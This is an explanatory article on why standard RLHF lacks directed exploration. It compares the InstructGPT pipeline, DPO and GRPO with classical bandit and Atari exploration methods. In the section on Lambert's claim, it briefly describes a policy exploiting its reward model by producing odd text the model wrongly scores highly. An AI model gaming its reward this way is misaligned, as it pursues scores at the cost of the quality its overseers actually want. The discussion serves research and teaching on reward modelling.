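# Exploration in RLHF: why the standard pipeline does not actively seek new training data

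## The RLHF pipeline and the claim that it does not explore

Reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF) trains an AI system on people's judgements of its output. In ordinary reinforcement learning, the system receives a numerical reward after each action, and training makes the better-rewarded actions more likely. Nobody has a formula for how good a short story or a piece of advice is, so developers who use RLHF ask people to compare outputs, then fit a second model to those choices and use its scores as the reward. *Open Problems and Fundamental Limitations of Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (Casper, Davies et al., 2023) credits a 2017 paper by Paul Christiano and colleagues with popularising the method in its present form. Researchers first tried it on simulated robots and Atari games. By 2023 it was a key part of training GPT-4, Claude, Bard and Llama 2-Chat.

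In reinforcement learning, exploration means gathering new data by trying things. A system that only repeats what has worked so far cannot find out whether something else works better. Many classical methods therefore give the system extra reward for doing things it has rarely done, but standard RLHF does not.

### One prompt through three stages

Most later work follows OpenAI's version of the pipeline. Ouyang, Wu and colleagues (2022) used it to turn the language model GPT-3 into InstructGPT in *Training language models to follow instructions with human feedback*, and *Towards Efficient Online Exploration for Reinforcement Learning with Human Feedback* (2025) still presents the same three stages as the standard pipeline. The example here is a prompt of the kind OpenAI's customers sent, a request for a short story in which a bear goes to the beach, befriends a seal and returns home. The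 example passes through all three stages, although a real prompt would not necessarily do so because OpenAI kept a separate set of prompts for each stage.

The first stage is supervised fine-tuning. One of about 40 contractors writes the bear story, and GPT-3 is trained to reproduce it, along with answers to some 13,000 other prompts. The resulting model follows instructions reasonably well. It serves as the reference model in the third stage, written $\pi_{\text{ref}}$, where $\pi(y \mid x)$ is the probability a model assigns to answer $y$ given prompt $x$.

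In the second stage the supervised model writes several bear stories of its own, between four and nine, and a contractor ranks them. A ranking of four stories yields six pairs; a ranking of nine yields 36. Each pair goes into the preference data $D$ as a triple: the prompt $x$, the preferred answer $y_w$ and the rejected answer $y_l$. For InstructGPT this stage used 33,000 prompts. The reward model $r(x,y)$ is a network that reads a prompt and an answer and puts out a single number. An old statistical model of choice, the Bradley-Terry model, connects those numbers to the rankings:

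$$P(y_1 \succ y_2 \mid x) = \frac{e^{r(x,y_1)}}{e^{r(x,y_1)} + e^{r(x,y_2)}} = \sigma\big(r(x,y_1) - r(x,y_2)\big), \qquad \sigma(z) = \frac{1}{1+e^{-z}}.$$

Only the difference between the scores matters. If one bear story scores 1.5 and another 0.5, the predicted chance that a person prefers the first is 73%; if they score the same, it is 50%. Training then adjusts the scores to make the recorded choices as probable as possible, which means minimising

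$$L(r) = -\,\mathbb{E}_{(x,y_w,y_l)\sim D}\big[\log \sigma\big(r(x,y_w) - r(x,y_l)\big)\big].$$

With the scores above, the pair adds 0.31 to the loss if the contractor preferred the first story and 1.31 if the contractor preferred the second, so a wrong prediction changes the scores much more. $D$ enters only through this loss. The reward model has evidence about the pairs in $D$ and extrapolates to everything else. That evidence is also noisy. The contractors agreed with one another about 73% of the time, so even an excellent reward model would often mispredict a single verdict.

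The contractors play no part in the third stage. The prompt now comes from a set of 31,000 that carry no human labels. The policy, which is the model in training and starts as a copy of the supervised model, writes a fresh bear story. The reward model scores it, and an algorithm called proximal policy optimization (PPO) shifts the policy towards stories that score well. The objective is expected reward minus a penalty:

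$$\max_{\pi}\; \mathbb{E}_{x\sim\rho,\; y\sim\pi(\cdot\mid x)}\big[r(x,y)\big] \;-\; \beta\,\mathbb{E}_{x\sim\rho}\Big[\mathrm{KL}\big(\pi(\cdot\mid x)\,\|\,\pi_{\text{ref}}(\cdot\mid x)\big)\Big].$$

Here $\rho$ is the distribution of training prompts. Training changes the policy $\pi$ and also depends on the answers that $\pi$ generates. KL, the Kullback-Leibler divergence, measures how far the policy has moved from the reference model. In practice, training subtracts the penalty $\beta \log\big(\pi(y\mid x)/\pi_{\text{ref}}(y\mid x)\big)$ from each story's score. If the policy has become ten times as likely as the reference model to write a given story, the deduction is about $2.3\beta$. *Direct Preference Optimization* (Rafailov, Sharma and colleagues, 2023) explains that the penalty keeps the policy near the text on which the reward model is accurate and keeps the answers from collapsing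 into a few high-scoring ones.

Rafailov and colleagues also found a way to skip the reward model. The objective above has an exact solution,

$$\pi^*(y\mid x) = \frac{1}{Z(x)}\,\pi_{\text{ref}}(y\mid x)\,e^{r(x,y)/\beta},$$

where $Z(x)$ only makes the probabilities sum to one. Solving for $r$ gives $\beta\log(\pi^*/\pi_{\text{ref}})$ plus a term that is the same for every answer to a prompt, and that term cancels in the Bradley-Terry difference. Direct preference optimization (DPO) therefore puts $\beta\log(\pi/\pi_{\text{ref}})$ in place of $r$ in the loss $L$ and trains the policy on $D$ directly. In its basic form the policy writes nothing during training, and the only prompts are those already in $D$.

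### Lambert's claim

Nathan Lambert argued in his newsletter, Interconnects, that finding new data is not "explicitly incentivized" at any step of RLHF. Lambert is a machine-learning researcher who had worked at Hugging Face and later wrote the book *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (2025). His post, *RLHF lit. review #1 and missing pieces in RLHF*, is dated 25 October 2023 in a third-party library of the newsletter. He wrote that RLHF interweaves three distributions: the input prompts, the reward model's training set, and the policy's capabilities. He allowed one exception, which he considered a bad one, because the policy is rewarded for finding odd text that the reward model wrongly scores highly.

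Lambert ran no experiment, but the claim concerns the design of the method, and the formulas bear him out. No stage of training changes $\rho$. The loss for the reward model is an average over whatever pairs $D$ happens to contain. The policy's objective is the least obvious of the three cases, and the exact solution settles it. Divide the probability of one answer by that of another:

$$\frac{\pi^*(y_1\mid x)}{\pi^*(y_2\mid x)} = \frac{\pi_{\text{ref}}(y_1\mid x)}{\pi_{\text{ref}}(y_2\mid x)}\; e^{(r(x,y_1)-r(x,y_2))/\beta}.$$

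Suppose two bear stories have the same score, but contractors have ranked hundreds of stories like the first and none like the second, so the second score is close to a guess. The policy that maximises the objective still produces the two stories in the same ratio as the reference model did, because the objective doesn't account for how often an answer has been tried or how uncertain the reward model's score is. The KL penalty does preserve some variety, as Rafailov and colleagues intended, but only variety the reference model already had.

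Lambert said that people explore in place of the algorithm when companies pay them to create data, a process he called inelegant. He connected this with offline reinforcement learning, the study of how to learn from a fixed set of past data. In a paper from an internship at DeepMind, he had argued that exploration should be addressed in the training data rather than in the training of the policy. The October post also gives a structural reason for the lack of exploration, which is that RLHF treats a whole completion as one action.

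In *LLM agents follow-up*, a post of 14 July, Lambert (2023) wrote that exploration is "almost never discussed" for language models. He found this surprising because exploration is a core topic in reinforcement learning and RLHF had become almost required for a good chatbot. None of the training runs he had seen were framed in terms of exploration. In July, he said that RLHF handles exploration within the training process, because the text a policy generates changes as the policy changes. By October, he was saying that RLHF does not really explore at all. The two statements can be reconciled by clarifying what "new data" refers to.

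The lack of an incentive to explore is also not, on its own, evidence of harm. Ouyang and colleagues' contractors preferred the answers of a 1.3-billion-parameter InstructGPT to those of the original 175-billion-parameter GPT-3, and the pipeline that produced this gain had no reward for novelty. Whether adding such a reward would have produced a larger gain, or the same gain with fewer human judgements, is an empirical question.

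### Three meanings of "new data"

If "new data" means new text, the claim is false except for basic DPO on a fixed dataset. The supervised model generates new stories for the contractors to rank, and PPO cannot run unless the policy keeps generating text. One pass over InstructGPT's 31,000 unlabelled prompts produces tens of thousands of answers that are not in any earlier dataset. The kind of text the policy samples also changes as the policy changes, which is what Lambert was describing in July.

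But a new bear story in the third stage adds no information about what people like, because its score comes from a reward model that learned about human preferences only from $D$. The policy can learn which of its stories the reward model rates highly, but it has no way to detect that the reward model is wrong.

Whether the pipeline collects new human judgements depends on how the developer runs it. In offline RLHF, people label one batch of pairs and then stop. Ouyang and colleagues note that the second and third stages can be repeated, with new comparisons drawn from the current best policy. Most of their own comparisons, however, came from supervised models, and only some came from PPO policies. Casper and colleagues write that the usual remedy for a reward model that has become inaccurate on the policy's newer text is to collect new labels after a certain number of policy updates.

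*Efficient Exploration at Scale* (2026) describes this arrangement and calls it periodic RLHF. People judge 400 batches of pairs, a reward model and a policy train on the judgements, and the trained policy generates the pairs for the next 400 batches. After people judge those, both models go back to their starting points and train again on all the judgements so far. Shorter periods give better results, according to the paper, but each period requires another full round of training. The paper's version of online RLHF avoids these repeated rounds by updating both models a little at a time as judgements come in.

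Periodic and online RLHF systems do collect new judgements, and their raters see text that the original model would seldom have written. But these systems don't actively choose what to ask about. In periodic RLHF, people judge on a schedule, and they see whatever the policy produces through ordinary sampling. Even if the reward model's predictions are very uncertain for sad endings, the next batch contains bear stories with sad endings only as often as the policy happens to write them.

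That leaves data sought on purpose: a prompt, an answer or a comparison that the learner picks because nobody has tried it or because the result would teach it something. Lambert's claim is true in this sense, and his word "incentivized" suggests that this is what he meant. Later technical papers make the same criticism more formally. *Exploratory Preference Optimization* (2024) faults existing methods that use online feedback for having no mechanism to encourage novelty or diversity, except for some that never update the language model. *Data-dependent Exploration for Online Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (2026) similarly describes the early online methods as exploring mostly through the randomness of the policy, without steering people's effort towards the informative comparisons.

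### Passive and active exploration

In *Efficient Exploration for LLMs*, Dwaracherla, Asghari and colleagues (2024) at Google DeepMind use the usual names for this contrast, passive and active exploration. In passive exploration, the language model samples both answers that go to the rater from $\pi(\cdot\mid x)$, drawing again if the two are identical. They describe this as the typical practice of RLHF systems at the time. Active exploration tailors interactions to elicit useful feedback. In their experiments, the model writes 100 candidate answers to each prompt, and an exploration algorithm picks the two that a simulated rater will compare. The prompts still come at random from a fixed set, so even their active methods choose only the answers.

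The boundary between active and passive exploration is less sharp than the names suggest. Dwaracherla and colleagues count a method as active even though it only favours candidates with high predicted reward and ignores uncertainty. A policy halfway through periodic RLHF has also been trained to favour such answers, but *General Exploratory Bonus for Optimistic Exploration in RLHF* (2025) classes ordinary sampling from an updated policy as passive. Dwaracherla and colleagues' method differs in purpose because it selects answers to get better feedback, whereas the updated policy writes high-scoring answers because high scores are its objective, and any feedback is a by-product.

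*General Exploratory Bonus for Optimistic Exploration in RLHF* also states the basic worry about passive exploration, that a policy may never try the best answer if it gives that answer a very small probability. If a policy would write its best kind of bear story once in 100,000 attempts, the chance of seeing one in 100 attempts is about 0.1%. Selecting the most informative pair from those 100 candidates does not help much, because the algorithm can only pick from what the model wrote. Getting better comparisons from text a model already produces is therefore a different problem from getting the model to produce text it would otherwise almost never write.

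## How classical reinforcement learning seeks new data

Reinforcement learning researchers usually introduce exploration through the multi-armed bandit, named after slot machines. A gambler faces a row of machines with unknown payout rates and plays one at each turn. Exploitation means playing the machine with the best record so far. Exploration means trying another machine in case it is better, which usually reduces winnings now but may increase them later. In *The Nonstochastic Multiarmed Bandit Problem*, Auer, Cesa-Bianchi and colleagues attribute the long interest in bandits to how simply they model this trade-off.

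### A bandit with two options

Suppose machine A has paid out on 60 of 100 plays and machine B on 2 of 4, so their observed means are 0.60 and 0.50. A greedy learner, which always takes the option with the highest observed mean, plays A and learns nothing more about B unless A's mean drops below 0.50. Four plays are weak evidence, because a machine that pays out 70% of the time still has a 35% chance of paying out no more than twice in four plays. If B is such a machine and A's true rate is 0.60, the greedy learner averages 0.10 fewer payouts per play than it would on B for as long as it keeps playing A.

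Auer, Cesa-Bianchi and Fischer (2002), in *Finite-time Analysis of the Multiarmed Bandit Problem*, studied a rule called UCB1, where UCB stands for upper confidence bound. The rule gives each machine the score

$$\bar{x}_i + \sqrt{\frac{2\ln t}{n_i}},$$

and plays the machine with the highest score. Here $\bar{x}_i$ is the mean payout of machine $i$, $n_i$ is the number of times the learner has played it, and $t$ is the total number of plays. After 104 plays, A scores 0.60 + 0.30 = 0.90 and B scores 0.50 + 1.52 = 2.02, so UCB1 plays B. No machine can pay out 202% of the time, of course. The high score reflects how little four plays rule out.

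This is an example of optimism, which means treating an uncertain option as if it were as good as the data allow. The effect shrinks as data come in. If B's mean stays at 0.50, B's score drops below A's after 54 more plays. If 0.50 is also B's true rate, those plays give up about five payouts in total, a small loss for protection against being stuck on the worse machine forever.

Theorists measure the cost of learning as regret, the gap between what the best machine would have paid on average and what the learner's choices paid. Lai and Robbins proved in 1985 that regret has to grow at least as fast as the logarithm of the number of plays, and *Finite-time Analysis of the Multiarmed Bandit Problem* showed that simple rules can match this rate throughout, not only in the long run. For UCB1, Cesa-Bianchi, in *The Multi-Armed Bandit Problem*, gives the bound

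$$\text{regret after } n \text{ plays} \;\le\; \frac{8K}{\Delta}\ln n + 5K,$$

where $K$ is the number of machines and $\Delta$ is the gap between the best machine and the runner-up. With two machines and a gap of 0.10, the bound after a million plays is about 2,200 payouts. A learner stuck on the worse machine would have lost 100,000.

### Randomness and directed search

Apart from ties, UCB1 is deterministic once the payouts are known. Many other rules explore by adding randomness. Epsilon-greedy usually plays the machine with the best mean, but with a small probability, epsilon, it picks a machine at random. With two machines and epsilon at 10%, B, which has the lower mean, gets 5% of the plays. Boltzmann exploration picks each machine with probability proportional to $e^{\text{mean}/T}$, where a lower temperature $T$ favours high means more strongly. At a temperature of 0.1, B gets 27%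 of the plays.

Neither rule accounts for how much the learner knows. If its mean were the same, B would get the same share after four million plays as after four. The rules can still work tolerably well with a handful of options, because the learner will soon try them all by chance. Cesa-Bianchi and Fischer proved regret bounds for variants of both rules in *Finite-Time Regret Bounds for the Multiarmed Bandit Problem*.

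Thompson sampling also uses randomness, but the amount depends on the evidence. The learner keeps a probability distribution over each machine's payout rate, draws one value from each distribution, and plays the machine with the highest draw. If every payout rate was equally plausible at the start, B has the highest draw about 32% of the time. If B had paid out on 200 of 400 plays, with the same mean of 0.50, it would have the highest draw only about 4% of the time. Thompson sampling is therefore a directed method despite its randomness, because the learner tries an option more often when that option's payout rate is uncertain.

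When a neural network chooses the actions, researchers often add an entropy bonus to the training objective. Entropy, $H(\pi) = -\sum_a \pi(a)\log\pi(a)$, is highest when all actions are equally likely, so rewarding it discourages the policy from settling on one action too early. The bonus is also undirected, because its formula uses only the policy's action probabilities and no record of past trials.

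Standard RLHF already has an entropy bonus of this kind inside its KL penalty. Written out for one prompt, the penalty term in the policy's objective is

$$-\beta\,\mathrm{KL}(\pi\,\|\,\pi_{\text{ref}}) = \beta H(\pi) + \beta\,\mathbb{E}_{y\sim\pi}\big[\log \pi_{\text{ref}}(y\mid x)\big].$$

The entropy part favours variety, and the other part favours answers that are likely under the reference model. The policy that maximises the whole objective is proportional to $\pi_{\text{ref}}\,e^{r/\beta}$, which is a Boltzmann rule with temperature $\beta$, weighted by the reference model. So RLHF does include undirected exploration, which is one of the classical ways to explore.

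### Why random actions fail in Montezuma's Revenge

A learner can try any option in a bandit with a single choice, but an untried situation in a video game may be hundreds of choices away, and a learner that explores by chance has to get all of them roughly right. If leaving a room takes 20 correct choices, each between two moves, random play succeeds about once in a million attempts, and it gets through two such rooms in a row about once in a trillion.

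Montezuma's Revenge, an Atari game, became the standard example of a hard exploration problem. The player moves through rooms full of traps, collecting keys that open doors to further rooms, and the first level alone has 24 rooms. In *Learning Montezuma's Revenge from a Single Demonstration* (2018), Tim Salimans and Richard Chen estimated that uniformly random actions earn about one reward every half a million steps. Reinforcement learning strengthens whatever earned a reward, so a learner has nothing to strengthen until it gets its first one. Later rewards are harder to reach. In *Exploration by Random Network Distillation* (2018), Burda, Edwards and colleagues write that a random agent leaves the first room only every few million steps, and that some rewards are hundreds of steps apart even under perfect play.

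Researchers responded by rewarding the agent for novelty. In the oldest version, the agent receives a bonus proportional to $1/\sqrt{N(s)}$ for visiting a situation, or state, $s$, where $N(s)$ is the number of times it has been there. The agent maximises the game's reward plus this bonus. Its estimate of future reward includes the bonus, so it values a familiar corridor that leads to an unfamiliar room. The agent can therefore plan a route to something new, which it could not do just by adding noise to its individual actions.

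Raw counts are useless in Atari, however, because the exact same screen rarely appears twice and nearly every count is zero or one. Bellemare, Srinivasan and colleagues (2016), in *Unifying Count-Based Exploration and Intrinsic Motivation*, replaced them with pseudo-counts. They trained a model to assign a probability to each screen, then checked how much that probability rose when the model saw the screen once more. If $\rho$ is the probability before and $\rho'$ the probability after, the pseudo-count is

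$$\hat{N} = \frac{\rho\,(1-\rho')}{\rho'-\rho}.$$

If seeing a screen once more doubles its estimated probability from 0.001 to 0.002, the pseudo-count is about 1, as if the agent had seen the screen once before. If the probability rises from 0.001 to 0.00101, the pseudo-count is about 100. A new screen that resembles old ones has a pseudo-count above zero. With the settings Bellemare and colleagues used, the bonus was 0.5 for a completely new screen, 0.05 for a pseudo-count of 1, and 0.005 for a pseudo-count of 100.

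Most published agents at the time scored close to zero on Montezuma's Revenge. With the bonus, an agent learned to move through 15 rooms within 50 million frames, and one run consistently reached 6,600 points by 100 million frames.

### Curiosity and its failure

Another family of methods rewards the agent for surprise. The agent trains a model to predict the next screen and earns a bonus when the prediction is wrong. Predictions tend to be poor in unfamiliar places, so the bonus draws the agent there. But predictions are also poor wherever the outcome is random. An agent with this bonus could sit forever in front of a television showing static, because it can never learn to predict the static. Researchers call this the noisy-TV problem.

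Exploration is worthwhile only where there is epistemic uncertainty, which more data would remove. Noise remains however much data the agent collects. In RLHF, disagreement between contractors is a source of noise, so a learner that sought out comparisons with unpredictable labels would partly be choosing ones where contractors disagree in ways that more labels cannot resolve.

Burda and colleagues at OpenAI designed random network distillation (RND) to avoid the problem. They froze a neural network with random weights and trained a second network to reproduce its output on the screens the agent had visited. The bonus is the second network's error, which shrinks as similar screens accumulate. The frozen network always gives the same output for the same screen, so the prediction target has no randomness for the agent to get stuck on. An agent trained on this bonus alone, without the game's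 score, found more than half of the first level's rooms.

With the game score restored as a reward, RND averaged 8,152 points, against 2,497 for the same algorithm, PPO, without a bonus. A bonus based on predicting what comes next averaged only 400, so the choice of bonus can matter more than whether to use one. The game in these tests randomly repeated some of the agent's actions. The agent with the prediction bonus ended up stepping back and forth across the boundary between two rooms because it could never predict which room it would be in next, which is an example of the noisy TV problem.

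RND also has limits. To finish the first level, the agent must save two keys for the last two doors instead of using them on easier doors that give points immediately. Burda and colleagues found that the bonus for saving the keys was too small to outweigh the lost points, and their agent rarely found the strategy by chance.

### Returning before exploring

Ecoffet, Huizinga and colleagues (2020) argued in *First return, then explore* that novelty bonuses leave two problems unsolved. An agent may forget how to get back to a promising place once the bonus there has worn off, which they call detachment. It may also fail to get back because it keeps making random moves on the way, which they call derailment.

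The Go-Explore method keeps an archive of the places it has reached. It repeatedly picks one, returns to it, takes random actions from there, and adds anything new to the archive. The 2019 paper *Go-Explore* specifies that the return includes no random exploration. The random actions are as undirected as epsilon-greedy's, so only the choice of where to start directs the exploration. In the main experiments the return was instant, because a game emulator can save and reload its state. A second phase then trained a policy on the best recorded routes, with random disturbances added so that the policy could not memorise a fixed list of moves.

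Go-Explore averaged 43,791 points on Montezuma's Revenge, compared with a previous best of 11,618. The average rose to 1,731,645, above the human record of 1.2 million, when Ecoffet and colleagues grouped states by room, position, level and keys instead of by a shrunken image of the screen. Much of the gain therefore came from people deciding which differences between states count as new.

| Method | Points on Montezuma's Revenge | Reported by |
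|---|---|---|
| PPO, no bonus | 2,497 | Burda and colleagues |
| Next-screen prediction bonus | 400 | Burda and colleagues |
| Pseudo-count bonus | 6,600 (one run) | Bellemare and colleagues |
| Random network distillation | 8,152 | Burda and colleagues |
| Go-Explore, shrunken screens | 43,791 | Ecoffet and colleagues |
| Go-Explore, hand-chosen features | 1,731,645 | Ecoffet and colleagues |
| Average human | 4,753 | Burda and colleagues |

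These scores are not a controlled comparison. The pseudo-count run used 100 million frames, whereas most of the RND experiments used about two billion, and Go-Explore could reload saved states while it explored. A simulated task in which a robot was rewarded only for putting an object on a particular shelf allows a closer comparison. PPO found no rewards in a billion frames. Neither did an agent with a count-based bonus, which used the same description of states as Go-Explore and 50 times as many frames as Go-Explore's exploration phase. Go-Explore found successful routes to all four shelves, and policies trained on those routes succeeded in 99% of trials.

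Montezuma's Revenge is also an extreme case. Bellemare and colleagues tested the A3C algorithm on 60 Atari games and counted a game as a failure if the score was less than 50% better than random play. A3C failed on 15 games without their bonus and on 10 with it. They noted that epsilon-greedy explores well enough for a large proportion of the 60. *Count-Based Exploration with Neural Density Models* (2017) attributed much of the renewed interest in novelty rewards to dissatisfaction with epsilon-greedy and Boltzmann rules. *Flipping Coins to Estimate Pseudocounts for Exploration in Reinforcement Learning* (2023) still described counting as principled but not the dominant approach in practice. In relying on sampling noise, RLHF departs less from ordinary reinforcement learning than the exploration literature might suggest.

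### How RLHF differs from the games

Classical agents usually start with random behaviour, whereas RLHF starts with a pretrained language model. A language model writes in tokens, which are words or pieces of words. If it picked each one at random from a vocabulary of 50,000, the chance of producing a particular ten-token phrase would be about 1 in $10^{47}$. The supervised model from the first stage of RLHF writes readable bear stories from the start, and the reward model scores each one, so the first signal doesn't take half a million steps to arrive. Salimans and Chen got a similar head start in Montezuma's Revenge by starting each episode from a point in one human demonstration. In both cases, human examples replace much of the exploration that would otherwise be needed, but training can then easily miss good answers that the examples don't lead to.

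Classical reinforcement learning and RLHF also differ in what an action changes. In Montezuma's Revenge, picking up a key lets the agent open a door and reach screens it could not otherwise have seen. In the standard RLHF setup, as Lambert explains in his book, the model's answer does not determine the next prompt, which training draws from a dataset. The policy therefore cannot reach new prompts through its answers, and can only explore different answers to the prompts it is given.

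Human feedback in RLHF also costs money, whereas a game emulator returns a score for free. Burda and colleagues could therefore use two billion frames. A reward model can score responses with little compute, but human judgements are expensive. In the bandit example, UCB1 spent 54 plays on a machine that turned out to be worse, which would matter little in an emulator but would be a real expense if each play were a paid comparison. Expensive feedback makes careless exploration worse, but it also makes a well-chosen question more valuable. *Aligning AI Agents via Information-Directed Sampling* (Jeon, 2024) studies a small bandit problem in which the agent pays to ask a human about their preferences. Naive exploration and Thompson sampling both did badly. Information-directed sampling, which weighs the expected loss from an action against the information it would yield, did well. One weakness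 of Thompson sampling in this setting is that it only picks actions that might earn the highest reward, and paying for an answer never does so in itself. Jeon's problem is a toy, so it shows that a standard method can fail when questions cost money, but not how large the effect would be for a language model.

The most important difference may be where the reward comes from. The emulator's score is correct by definition even when a game agent reaches a new room, whereas an RLHF policy that writes a new kind of story gets an estimate from a reward model that was trained on nothing like it. *The Alignment Ceiling* (Lambert and Calandra, 2023) reports that reward models usually reach at most 60 to 75% accuracy on held-out comparisons that resemble their training data. A count bonus, which leads an agent to new facts about the game in Montezuma's Revenge, would lead the policy in the third stage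 of RLHF to text on which its reward is least reliable.

Finally, RLHF penalises the policy for moving away from the reference model it started from. An agent that starts with random behaviour has no reason to stay close to it. Suppose the reference model writes one kind of bear story once in 100,000 attempts, and all other stories have the same score. Under the exact solution to the RLHF objective, the rare kind must score $11.5\beta$ higher than the others before the trained policy writes it half the time, where $\beta$ is the penalty's coefficient. Whatever its other benefits, the penalty makes it harder to discover anything the reference model rarely writes. In July 2023, Lambert thought the narrow role of exploration made sense for RLHF as people then practised it, because the training mainly extracted preferences from a reward model.

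### Does one completion count as one action?

In an October 2023 post in Interconnects, Lambert based his structural argument against exploration in RLHF on the fact that "each completion is aggregated as 1 action". Without a sequence of actions, he argued, the algorithm cannot start to learn which new behaviours lead to reward in the long run.

Lambert and Calandra describe standard RLHF as a contextual bandit, in which the learner sees some information and then makes a single choice with no later consequences. The prompt is the information and the whole answer is the choice. Such a learner can still explore. A gambler choosing between two slot machines also takes single actions with no later consequences, and faces the exploration problem in its purest form. UCB1 and Thompson sampling were both designed for that problem.

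*Sample-Efficient Alignment for LLMs* (2024) treats language model training as a contextual dueling bandit, in which the learner picks two answers to a prompt and finds out only which one wins. The paper builds a Thompson sampling algorithm for this setting and reports that it needed little feedback to align models with 1, 2.8 and 6.9 billion parameters. The algorithm could evidently explore on purpose even though each answer is treated as a single action.

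Lambert's argument establishes only that a learner that treats a story as one action lacks two things. It gets no practice at working out which of several decisions, made minutes or days apart, led to a good result, and it can't reach a new situation by acting, because its actions don't affect which situation comes next. Credit assignment over time and reaching new situations are both part of what makes Montezuma's Revenge hard, and methods such as Go-Explore exist to deal with them. Go-Explore keeps an archive of places to return to, which would be of no use to a contextual bandit.

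The number of possible actions is a bigger obstacle for RLHF than having only one action per episode. UCB1 begins by playing every machine once, but a policy cannot try every possible bear story. It will almost never write the same long story twice, so raw counts are as uninformative as they were for the Atari agents. A directed exploration method for language models needs some way to account for similarity between answers, as pseudo-counts do for screens.

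### The token-level view

One can also describe the same process as a long sequence of actions. In Lambert and Calandra's formal version, the policy observes the text so far, and each action is the next token. A 300-token story is then 300 actions with a single reward at the end. Working out which tokens contributed to that reward is a credit assignment problem, even within one answer.

In this sequence, unlike in a game, the next state is always the old text plus the new token. This rule is known and has no randomness, so the policy doesn't have to learn how the environment responds and has no random noise to get stuck on. A developer can also start from any partial story by pasting it in and letting the model continue. Go-Explore needed an emulator with saved states to do the same in games.

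Rare answers can still be as hard to find by sampling as a distant room in Montezuma's Revenge. If a much better story depends on ten choices in a row, each of which the policy makes 30% of the time, the policy will write it about once in 170,000 attempts. No single choice is unusual, but their probabilities multiply, as they do for random moves in the game, so the policy can sample thousands of fluent, different stories without producing the better one.

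When something outside the model responds, such as a user who asks for changes to the story, what the model writes affects what it sees next, as a move does in the game. Neither the model nor the developer knows the reply in advance. Lambert expected exploration to return to language models through such multi-turn conversations. In October 2023 he considered the infrastructure the main obstacle, because training slows almost to a halt if it has to wait for people to answer.

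## Prompts, a distribution the model cannot change

An RLHF policy cannot reach new prompts through its answers, and the gradient of the training objective shows that training cannot shift the prompt distribution $\rho$ either. If $\theta$ stands for the policy's parameters, the gradient is

$$\mathbb{E}_{x\sim\rho,\;y\sim\pi_\theta(\cdot\mid x)}\left[\left(r(x,y)-\beta\log\frac{\pi_\theta(y\mid x)}{\pi_{\text{ref}}(y\mid x)}\right)\nabla_\theta\log\pi_\theta(y\mid x)\right].$$

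The last factor changes how likely the policy is to give an answer $y$ to a prompt $x$. The prompt distribution $\rho$ does not depend on $\theta$, so the gradient has no second term containing $\nabla_\theta\log\rho(x)$, and training cannot make some prompts more frequent.

Letting the policy choose its own prompts would not produce exploration. The objective rewards high scores, so the policy would drift towards prompts that are easy to answer well. Choosing useful prompts requires a separate objective.

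For a game agent, the probability of a whole sequence of situations $s$ and actions $a$ is

$$p(s_0)\prod_t \pi_\theta(a_t\mid s_t)\,p(s_{t+1}\mid s_t,a_t),$$

where the last factor is the game's response to a move. Training that makes a move more likely therefore also makes the situations it leads to more likely. Standard RLHF has no such factor. Ouyang and colleagues describe their PPO environment as one that presents a random customer prompt, scores the answer and ends the episode.

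Their contractors labelled 3.5% of the reward-model prompts as classification tasks, and the PPO prompts had a similar mix. A policy therefore gets about 35 classification tasks per thousand prompts, whether it is bad at them or has mastered them. Exploration bonuses for answers don't change this proportion. In *Data-dependent Exploration for Online Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback*, every round still begins with a random draw from $\rho$.

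### Who supplies the prompts

Since the policy cannot look for new prompts, people have to do it. InstructGPT's training prompts came from OpenAI's contractors and customers in these numbers:

| Stage | Written by contractors | Sent by customers |
|---|---|---|
| Supervised fine-tuning | 11,295 | 1,430 |
| Reward model | 6,623 | 26,584 |
| PPO | 0 | 31,144 |

The first contractor figure overstates the variety, because Ouyang and colleagues built several prompts from one instruction by attaching different examples to it. Contractors had to write the prompts for the first InstructGPT models because customers seldom sent instructions to the original GPT-3. Once an early InstructGPT model was available on OpenAI's Playground, a web interface for trying out models, OpenAI could collect the instructions that customers typed there. A model therefore influenced later prompts, but only through a product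 release and its users, not through a training algorithm.

The PPO prompts came from roughly 5,200 customers, an average of six each. OpenAI removed prompts that shared a long opening with another prompt and accepted at most 200 from any one user.

*Olmo 3* (2025), the report on an open model family from the Allen Institute for AI, describes a more recent mix of prompts. The reinforcement learning stage for its reasoning models used 104,869 prompts: 30,186 maths problems, 30,186 instructions with checkable constraints, 23,110 coding problems and 21,387 general chat prompts. Programs graded most of the answers, and an AI judge graded the chat responses. Most of the prompts came from existing collections, including WildChat, a corpus of real conversations between users and chatbots.

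The developers then reshaped this material by hand. In an intermediate set of 57,819 chat prompts, a role-play character called Natsuki appeared 1,284 times and another called Monika 1,243 times. The developers capped every character at ten appearances. The cap is a rough manual version of a count-based rule, since it gives less weight to whatever has already appeared often.

The engineers also had to decide how much of each dataset to use. They trained on individual datasets separately, tracked benchmark scores over the first 500 to 1,000 steps, and favoured the datasets that looked most promising. This is exploration in the bandit sense, with the engineers choosing which datasets to try. Because each trial was a long training run, they could not test the full range of datasets. For the 32-billion-parameter model, they reused the mix from the 7-billion-parameter one.

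It is hard to say how much the mix of prompts matters. It mattered a great deal for some skills in Olmo's supervised stage, where adding up to 100,000 examples of one kind of instruction prompt to a base mix raised the score on IFEval, a test of following explicit instructions, from 35.7 to 70.4. But in a reinforcement learning comparison in *Where and What to Reward?* (2026), matching the prompts to the subject of the test brought almost no advantage. A model trained on 5,000 chat prompts, only 4.4% of them about mathematics or statistics, scored 79.2 on the MATH500 benchmark, while a model trained on maths problems with verifiable rewards scored 79.8.

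### Prompts that give no signal

The choice of prompts matters in a more mechanical way when training compares several answers to the same prompt, as in group relative policy optimization (GRPO). In the version that *Olmo 3* uses, the policy writes $G$ answers and each one gets an advantage,

$$A_i = r(x,y_i)-\frac{1}{G}\sum_{j=1}^{G} r(x,y_j).$$

Training makes an answer with a positive advantage more likely and one with a negative advantage less likely. Suppose the policy writes eight answers to a maths problem, and a checker gives 1 to a correct answer and 0 to a wrong one. If all eight are correct or all eight are wrong, every score equals the mean, so every advantage is zero and the answers use computing time without changing the policy. If exactly one is correct, the mean is 0.125, so the correct answer gets an advantage of 0.875 and each wrong one gets −0.125.

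Standard GRPO also divides by the standard deviation of the scores, which turns these advantages into 2.65 and −0.38. With four correct answers out of eight, the advantages would be 1 and −1. Olmo's developers dropped the division because it gives extra weight to problems that the model nearly always or nearly never solves.

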